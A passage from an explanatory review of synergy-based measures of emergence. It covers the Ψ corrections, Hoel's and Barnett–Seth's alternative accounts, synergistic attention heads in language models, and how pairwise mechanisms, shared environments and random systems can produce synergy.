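| System | Ψ | Ψ after the first correction |
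|---|---|---|
| Boids, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Schooling fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction reveals emergence that the original score missed, but it also changes the flocking result. With every correction applied, the rigid flock with no avoidance scored highest, so the original peak at moderate avoidance, where the boids look most like real birds, was partly due to over-counting. Sas and colleagues call this result unexpected and want to explore the settings more finely before drawing firm conclusions.

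A drawback of the corrected versions is that, unlike plain Ψ, they require a choice of redundancy measure. Sas and colleagues used the minimum-mutual-information rule, which gives the highest redundancy and so the largest possible first correction. Another measure would give lower scores.

### Two coins on a table

The word "causal" in causal emergence usually means only that one thing predicts another. Mediano and colleagues point out that the formulas can be applied to any joint distribution of present and future states. If an experimenter produces that distribution by intervening on the system, and some further conditions hold, the results can support claims about cause and effect. With observational data, the results only show prediction, which an unmeasured common cause could explain. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) builds intervention into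 the definition by calculating synergy after setting the sources to a maximum-entropy distribution.

The results also depend on what counts as a part. If two fair coins are tossed and left on a table, whether they match now perfectly predicts whether they will match later, but neither coin alone helps predict this. Ψ is therefore 1 bit and Γ is zero, so matching counts as emergent and even as causally decoupled, although the coins never interact. If we instead take the parts to be the first coin and whether the coins match, matching is no longer emergent, because it is a part. The face of the second coin is now emergent, because both new parts are needed to determine it.

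Mediano and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature of the theory, because an account of how wholes relate to parts should give different results when the parts change. That is a fair reply for systems with natural parts, such as birds or cells, but it is less reassuring for brain recordings, where each electrode may pick up a mixture of sources. Rosas and colleagues suggest that emergence under every reasonable choice of parts might be a stronger kind, but leave the question open.

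The coins also show that the theory depends partly on which version of PID is used. Under the identity property, the coins would have no synergy about their joint future but 1 bit of synergy about whether they will match, even though whether they match is a function of that future. The proof that Ψ works assumes that processing a target cannot create synergy, so it excludes measures that satisfy the identity property.

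Finally, synergy may be too common for its mere presence to mean much. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, found that randomly generated systems become dominated by synergy as they grow. Fewer than one in a thousand Gaussian systems with eight variables had a positive Ω. Their result concerns dependence at a single moment, and nobody yet knows whether synergy also dominates large real systems.

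### Other accounts of emergence

Erik Hoel defines causal emergence differently. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, describe it as a gain in causal strength at larger scales, where causal relationships can be less uncertain. Hoel's original measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a system's present and next states after an intervention makes every present state equally likely. Under this measure, causal emergence is the amount by which the effective information of a coarser description exceeds that of the detailed one.

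Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it jumps at random to one of those three, and it never leaves the fourth. The effective information is 0.81 bits. Grouping the first three states gives two states that each always lead to themselves, with an effective information of 1 bit, so the coarser description gains 0.19 bits. The gain comes from the intervention, which makes the two groups equally likely. If the original four states are equally likely, the grouped description also carries 0.81 bits.

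Ordinary mutual information is never higher for a coarser description, because grouping states can only discard information. Hoel gets around this by changing the distribution of states, and Rosas by comparing the whole with its parts taken one at a time. Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's intervention may count transitions that a system never makes in practice, and that it requires knowing the exact transition probabilities. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), Klein and colleagues applied Hoel's approach to protein networks from more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones.

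Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth propose a third criterion, dynamical independence. A large-scale variable meets it when adding the parts' past to the variable's own past does not improve predictions of its future. This identifies self-contained levels of description, whether or not they involve synergy. For example, a single part unaffected by the others would qualify but could not be emergent in Rosas's sense.

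In the abstract for Mind & Life Europe's *MLE Friends Talk with Dr Fernando Rosas* (2025), Rosas argues for a "pragmatic and pluralistic stance" on emergence, and does not claim that synergy is its only valid basis. He treats self-contained levels and synergy as complementary, the first concerning the separation of scales and the second the interactions between them.

### Synergy inside language models

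Rosas and others have applied these ideas to AI. A language model uses a stack of layers to generate text in small units called tokens. Many of its calculations take place in attention heads, which combine information from earlier tokens. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, treated these heads as the parts of a system. They gave models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, and recorded the size of each head's output over 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they used ΦID to calculate how much information stayed synergistic over time and how much stayed redundant. They then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

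Synergy was highest in the middle layers and redundancy in the first and last. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model whose parts were specialised sub-networks called experts. The pattern was absent at first in Pythia-1B, a model with published training snapshots, and developed as the model learned.

To test whether the synergistic heads matter, the team disabled heads one after another. Disabling the most synergistic heads first changed the models' outputs more than disabling heads in random order. In a second test, they added noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic heads and least when they added it to the most redundant ones.

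They also trained a small language model for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads, with five runs per condition. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, updating the synergistic half gave better results than updating a random half (Hedges' *g* of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' *g* measures a difference relative to the variation between runs, so a value of 5.0 shows a very consistent advantage but not necessarily a large gain in accuracy. Supervised training on worked solutions produced no significant difference.

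These interventions are better evidence than correlations alone, but they do not isolate the effect of synergy. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which might matter for some other reason. Comparing heads within the same layer would help to settle this. The analysis also reduces each head's output to one number, and it considers only pairs of heads, so it cannot detect synergy that requires three or more.

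### A test for claims of emergence in AI

AI researchers often call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly in larger models, but such jumps can be artefacts of how a test is scored. Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They propose looking for synergy between pairs of parts, unique information in a chosen feature, or a positive Ψ.

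One of their examples is an experiment by Riedl in which groups of ten language-model agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Both the pairwise test and Ψ indicated emergence. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the interaction between the two did, which suggests that the agents needed both different roles and a shared aim.

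Riedl and Rosas also consider people working with AI. In a study by Riedl and Weidmann, people with AI help improved even on questions the AI could not answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. The AI might instead have prompted them to recall something they already knew. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is synergy too, since the knowledge shows up in the answers only when person and AI interact. This follows from their definition, but it makes the claim weaker than it sounds, because a good reminder would count as emergence.

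Riedl and Rosas also answer objections to the proposal as a whole. Some critics prefer simpler measures, including the O-information. Riedl and Rosas agree that these are useful and often necessary, but argue that researchers need the distinction between synergy and redundancy to interpret them. They add that other frameworks describe which parts interact, or find useful large-scale variables, without identifying the type of information involved. Another objection is that language models, groups of agents and human-AI teams are too different to share one theory. Riedl and Rosas regard this as an empirical question and offer testable predictions. For example, grokking, in which a model suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, should coincide with a shift from redundancy to synergy.

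They concede that the theory does not specify which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a whole layer, and the choice can affect whether the test finds synergy. Their advice to check robustness therefore applies to all four choices.

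## From 2022: high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours

In 2022, Rosas and several co-authors warned against concluding from synergy in data that the variables interact in groups of three or more, a conclusion that a simulation in the 2019 paper on the O-information had seemed to support. Later work has shown that pairwise rules can produce synergy, that group rules can produce none, and that variables with no influence on one another can also have it.

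### Five spins with random interactions

Physicists model magnets using spins, which are variables that equal either +1 or −1. A formula called a Hamiltonian gives each arrangement of the spins an energy, and low-energy arrangements are the most likely. A pairwise term, −J₁₂x₁x₂, favours matching spins if J₁₂ is positive and opposite spins if it is negative. A three-way term, −J₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃, favours one sign for the product of three spins, and that sign can't be determined from any two of them.

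Rosas and colleagues generated random systems of five spins, drawing each J from a standard normal distribution, and varied the maximum number of spins in a term. Ω was usually very close to zero with only pairwise terms, and became negative as they allowed larger groups. They concluded that Ω fits the traditional idea of high-order interactions in physics.

However, the interactions in this test were weak because the simulation scaled every J down by a factor of ten. At a typical strength of 0.1, a three-way term alone gives its three spins an Ω of about −0.007 bits, whatever the sign of J. A triangle of pairwise terms gives about 0.001 bits, positive or negative depending on the signs of the three Js, so the contributions tend to cancel across random systems. A value near zero therefore doesn't show that pairwise rules cannot produce synergy. The same paper notes that models with overlapping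 pairwise interactions can have an Ω of either sign.

### A triangle that cannot agree to differ

The 2022 warning was a reply to *The physics of higher-order interactions in complex systems* (Battiston, Amico and colleagues, 2021), which argued that ordinary networks are too limited because their links can only join pairs. It recommended structures such as hypergraphs, whose links can join three or more elements. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) distinguished how a system is generated from the patterns in its data. A high-order mechanism is a generating rule under which three or more elements interact in a way that cannot be broken down into interactions among fewer. A high-order behaviour is a statistical pattern in the resulting data that cannot be seen in smaller groups of variables. In a system of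 spins, the mechanism is the set of terms in the Hamiltonian, and the behaviour is found in the probabilities of the spins' arrangements.

Their example of a mismatch has three spins that interact only in pairs, and each tends to differ from the other two. Each spin can take only two values, so at least two spins must match. Physicists call such a system frustrated. At low temperature, the two arrangements in which all three spins match are unlikely, and the other six are equally likely.

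The joint entropy is then log₂6, or 2.585 bits, and the individual entropies add up to 3 bits, so TC is 0.415 bits. Any two spins match a third of the time, so each pair has a mutual information of 0.082 bits, and the three pairs together have 0.245 bits. For three variables, Ω equals this pairwise sum minus TC, which is −0.17 bits, so the system is synergy-dominated even though it has no group interaction.

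The correspondence describes this as behaviour that pairwise statistics cannot explain, which is too strong. Each pair matches a third of the time, so the average number of matching pairs is exactly one. Since every arrangement has at least one matching pair, none can have three, and the pairwise probabilities alone rule out the uniform arrangements. In fact, they determine the whole distribution, even though the frustrated triangle has more interdependence than its pairwise informations add up to. XOR is different, because its pairs have the same probabilities as pairs of independent coins.

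Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, makes this point with a stricter definition of statistical order: the size of the largest group of variables that must share a term when the log-probability is written as a sum. The triangle has order two by that definition. For systems in equilibrium, this order always matches the order of the Hamiltonian, so part of the mismatch comes from using Ω to describe behaviour. Away from equilibrium, the two orders can differ, and pairwise rules can produce statistics of order three or higher.

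### Which pairwise systems are synergistic

Caprioglio, Mediano and Berthouze (2025), in *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems*, generalised the triangle. For Gaussian variables with weak correlations ρ, they found that

$$\Omega \approx \sum_{i<j<k} \rho_{ij}\,\rho_{jk}\,\rho_{ik},$$

with Ω in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A triangle with one or three negative correlations therefore contributes synergy, and a triangle with none or two contributes redundancy. They proved that a system is synergy-dominated if its correlations are "antibalanced", which means that the variables can be split into two sets with negative correlations inside each set and positive ones between them. The proof assumes fairly weak correlations, but they found no exceptions among stronger ones.

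They also studied the interactions that generate the correlations. For a standard model of noisy, linearly coupled variables, they proved that synergy-dominance requires some antibalanced interactions when there are only three variables or when the interactions are weak. Simulations of spins and oscillators were consistent with this. In exchange rates and brain scans, every group of variables whose triangles were antibalanced on average was synergy-dominated (negative Ω).

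### Group interactions that leave no trace

The opposite inference, from group interactions to synergy, is also unreliable. Robiglio, Neri and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems*, simulated two models with 200 nodes, in which some triplets interacted as a group and others only through their three pairwise links. One was a spin model, and the other was a model of social contagion, in which a person can catch an idea from one neighbour or, at an additional rate, from two members of the same group at once. They tracked synergy over time with a version of Ω that measures how the present states of some nodes predict the next state of another, given that node's own past.

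All kinds of triplets, even randomly chosen ones, showed some synergy. True groups showed significantly more, but only when the group interaction was strong enough and nothing else hid it. In the spin model, strong pairwise interactions made nearly all the spins align, which left almost no variation to carry information. In the contagion model, the groups had no effect to detect when the idea died out. A measure based on pairs barely distinguished true groups from pairwise triangles in either model.

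Danovski, Meloni and Starnini (2026), in *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, found that behavioural signatures in the contagion model also appeared in groups of a size at which no mechanism acted directly, if a mechanism of another size was active nearby. Synergy was the best guide to the true group size among the measures they compared, but when pairwise contagion was strong, even synergy could not distinguish groups from pairwise links.

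In *With Behaviors Like These in Complex Systems, Who Needs Mechanisms?* (2025), Daniele Marinazzo, a co-author of the 2022 correspondence, argues that behaviours are worth studying in their own right, since accurate prediction often doesn't require knowing every interaction. But working out how a system will respond to an intervention still requires knowing its mechanisms. For example, a synergy measurement alone would not show whether separating three people would stop an idea from spreading.

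### Synergy from shared surroundings

Variables that do not interact can still have synergy if they respond to the same environment. Abril-Bermúdez, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior*, modelled three variables, which could be the populations of three species. Each receives its own random shocks and responds to shared ones, such as the weather. They proved that Ω cannot be negative if the strength of each response is constant, because the three variables then carry noisy copies of the same signal.

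Synergy becomes possible when the responses change over time. In one simulation, the first variable responded steadily to the shared shocks, while the second variable's response faded and the third's grew. The second therefore mostly reflected early shocks and the third later ones, while the first reflected both. Ω began positive and turned negative. To see why, suppose the first variable has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with each other. Their formula gives an Ω of −0.27 bits. They also found synergy with constant responses when they added direct interactions, even without a three-way term.

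The theorem applies to a single stream of Gaussian shocks. If the surroundings instead consist of two independent coin flips, one variable could copy the first flip, another could copy the second, and a third could record whether the two flips differ. These three variables form an XOR, although none of them influences another and their responses never change.

### Synergy from seeking difference

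In the frustrated triangle, the interactions are fixed from the start. Caprioglio and Berthouze (2026) asked in *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* whether a system could organise itself into a synergistic state. Each element in their model has a list of two-valued traits, such as opinions. Under homophily, elements become more like neighbours they mostly agree with and less like those they mostly disagree with. Heterophily reverses both tendencies, so each pair moves towards agreeing on about half their traits.

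Such a pair shares little information, but the differences among three elements constrain one another. On any one trait, either all three elements agree or exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the total number of disagreements is always even. The same restriction frustrates the three spins, and it links the elements as a group even though the rule compares only two at a time.

With three traits and an intermediate balance between the two tendencies, the favoured arrangements have two pairs that differ on one trait and one pair that differs on two. The paper's formulas give an average mutual information of 0.50 bits per pair. Conditioning on the third element raises this to 0.84 bits, so Ω is −0.34. If elements mainly avoid similar neighbours, every pair differs on two traits and Ω is +0.83. Heterophily is therefore synergistic only in some parameter ranges, while homophily was dominated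 by redundancy throughout. Simulated networks of up to 50 elements showed the same pattern.

### How common is synergy?

To show that synergy dominates large random systems, Liardi and colleagues had to choose how to draw them. A distribution over *n* binary variables is a list of 2ⁿ probabilities that add up to 1, and they first gave every such list an equal chance of being drawn. The expected Ω is then close to a straight line:

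$$E[\Omega] \approx 0.85 - 0.19\,n \ \text{nats}.$$

This is about −1.1 nats for 10 variables and −3.0 for 20, and it falls without limit as *n* grows.

This happens because the two parts of Ω grow differently. In a random list, some joint states are more likely than others by chance. Ignoring one variable adds the probabilities together in pairs, which makes them somewhat more even, and ignoring several removes nearly all the unevenness. Small groups of variables therefore look like independent fair coins. The total constraint, TC, levels off at about 0.42 nats. But the other variables together still predict about 0.19 of the 0.69 nats in each variable, however many there are, so DTC keeps growing.

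Liardi and colleagues proved that Ω falls without limit for a family of random lists of probabilities, from very uneven to nearly uniform. It falls more slowly when the probabilities are closer to equal, and raising the Dirichlet parameter from 1 to 10 changes the slope from −0.19 to −0.02 nats per variable.

For Gaussian variables, they drew covariance matrices from a Wishart distribution with as many degrees of freedom as variables, and the expected Ω fell even faster, in proportion to *n* log *n*. Drawing a matrix this way is equivalent to estimating the covariances of *n* independent variables from only *n* observations, which produces many strong chance correlations. More degrees of freedom would give weaker correlations and an expected Ω closer to zero.

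Small systems are more evenly divided. Of all possible correlation matrices for three Gaussian variables, about 63% by volume have a negative Ω. For three spins with pairwise interactions of strength −1 to 1, the figure is 45%. Whether most systems are synergy-dominated therefore depends on which systems are included and how they are weighted.

### What simpler models leave out

Many standard statistical models cannot represent synergy-dominated systems. In a tree-shaped model, each variable depends directly on at most one other, its parent. Liardi and colleagues proved that Ω is never negative in such a model. The simplest case is a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, which influences X₃. Once X₂ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₃, so the conditional mutual information is zero and Ω equals I(X₁;X₃), which cannot be negative. The general proof writes Ω as a sum of three-way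 terms and shows that none of them can be negative in a tree.

The theorem covers only trees whose variables are all measured. In the example with two coins as surroundings, the coins together act as a single parent of the three variables. Including that parent gives an Ω of +1, and leaving it out gives −1.

A variable with several independent parents has the opposite effect, because learning its value makes the parents informative about one another. If a lawn is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler was probably on. If one variable has all the others as independent parents, Ω is zero or negative. Analysts often prefer trees because they can find the best tree efficiently, whereas finding the best general network is computationally hard.

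Liardi and colleagues also tested models that allow every pairwise interaction. They generated systems of three, six and nine variables with high-order structure, then fitted pairwise spin models to the binary systems and Gaussian models to the continuous ones. The fitted models reproduced the averages and covariances to within about 1%, but had higher Ω and lower overall interdependence, Σ, than the original systems. More redundancy could explain the higher Ω but not the lower Σ, so the models had probably lost synergy. The loss grew with the number of variables. Factor analysis, which explains many variables through a few hidden ones, showed a similar loss, which was greater with fewer factors.

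Some loss was inevitable because the team deliberately generated structure that pairwise models cannot fully represent. The size of the loss in real data depends on how much of this structure they contain, but the study used only synthetic systems. Liardi and colleagues give reasons why real systems might be more redundant or more synergistic than random ones. Evolution may favour redundancy because it protects organisms against errors and noise, but some physical systems move towards critical points on their own, and earlier studies have found more synergy there. The team proposes fitting the same simple models to real datasets from many fields to measure how much synergy the models miss.
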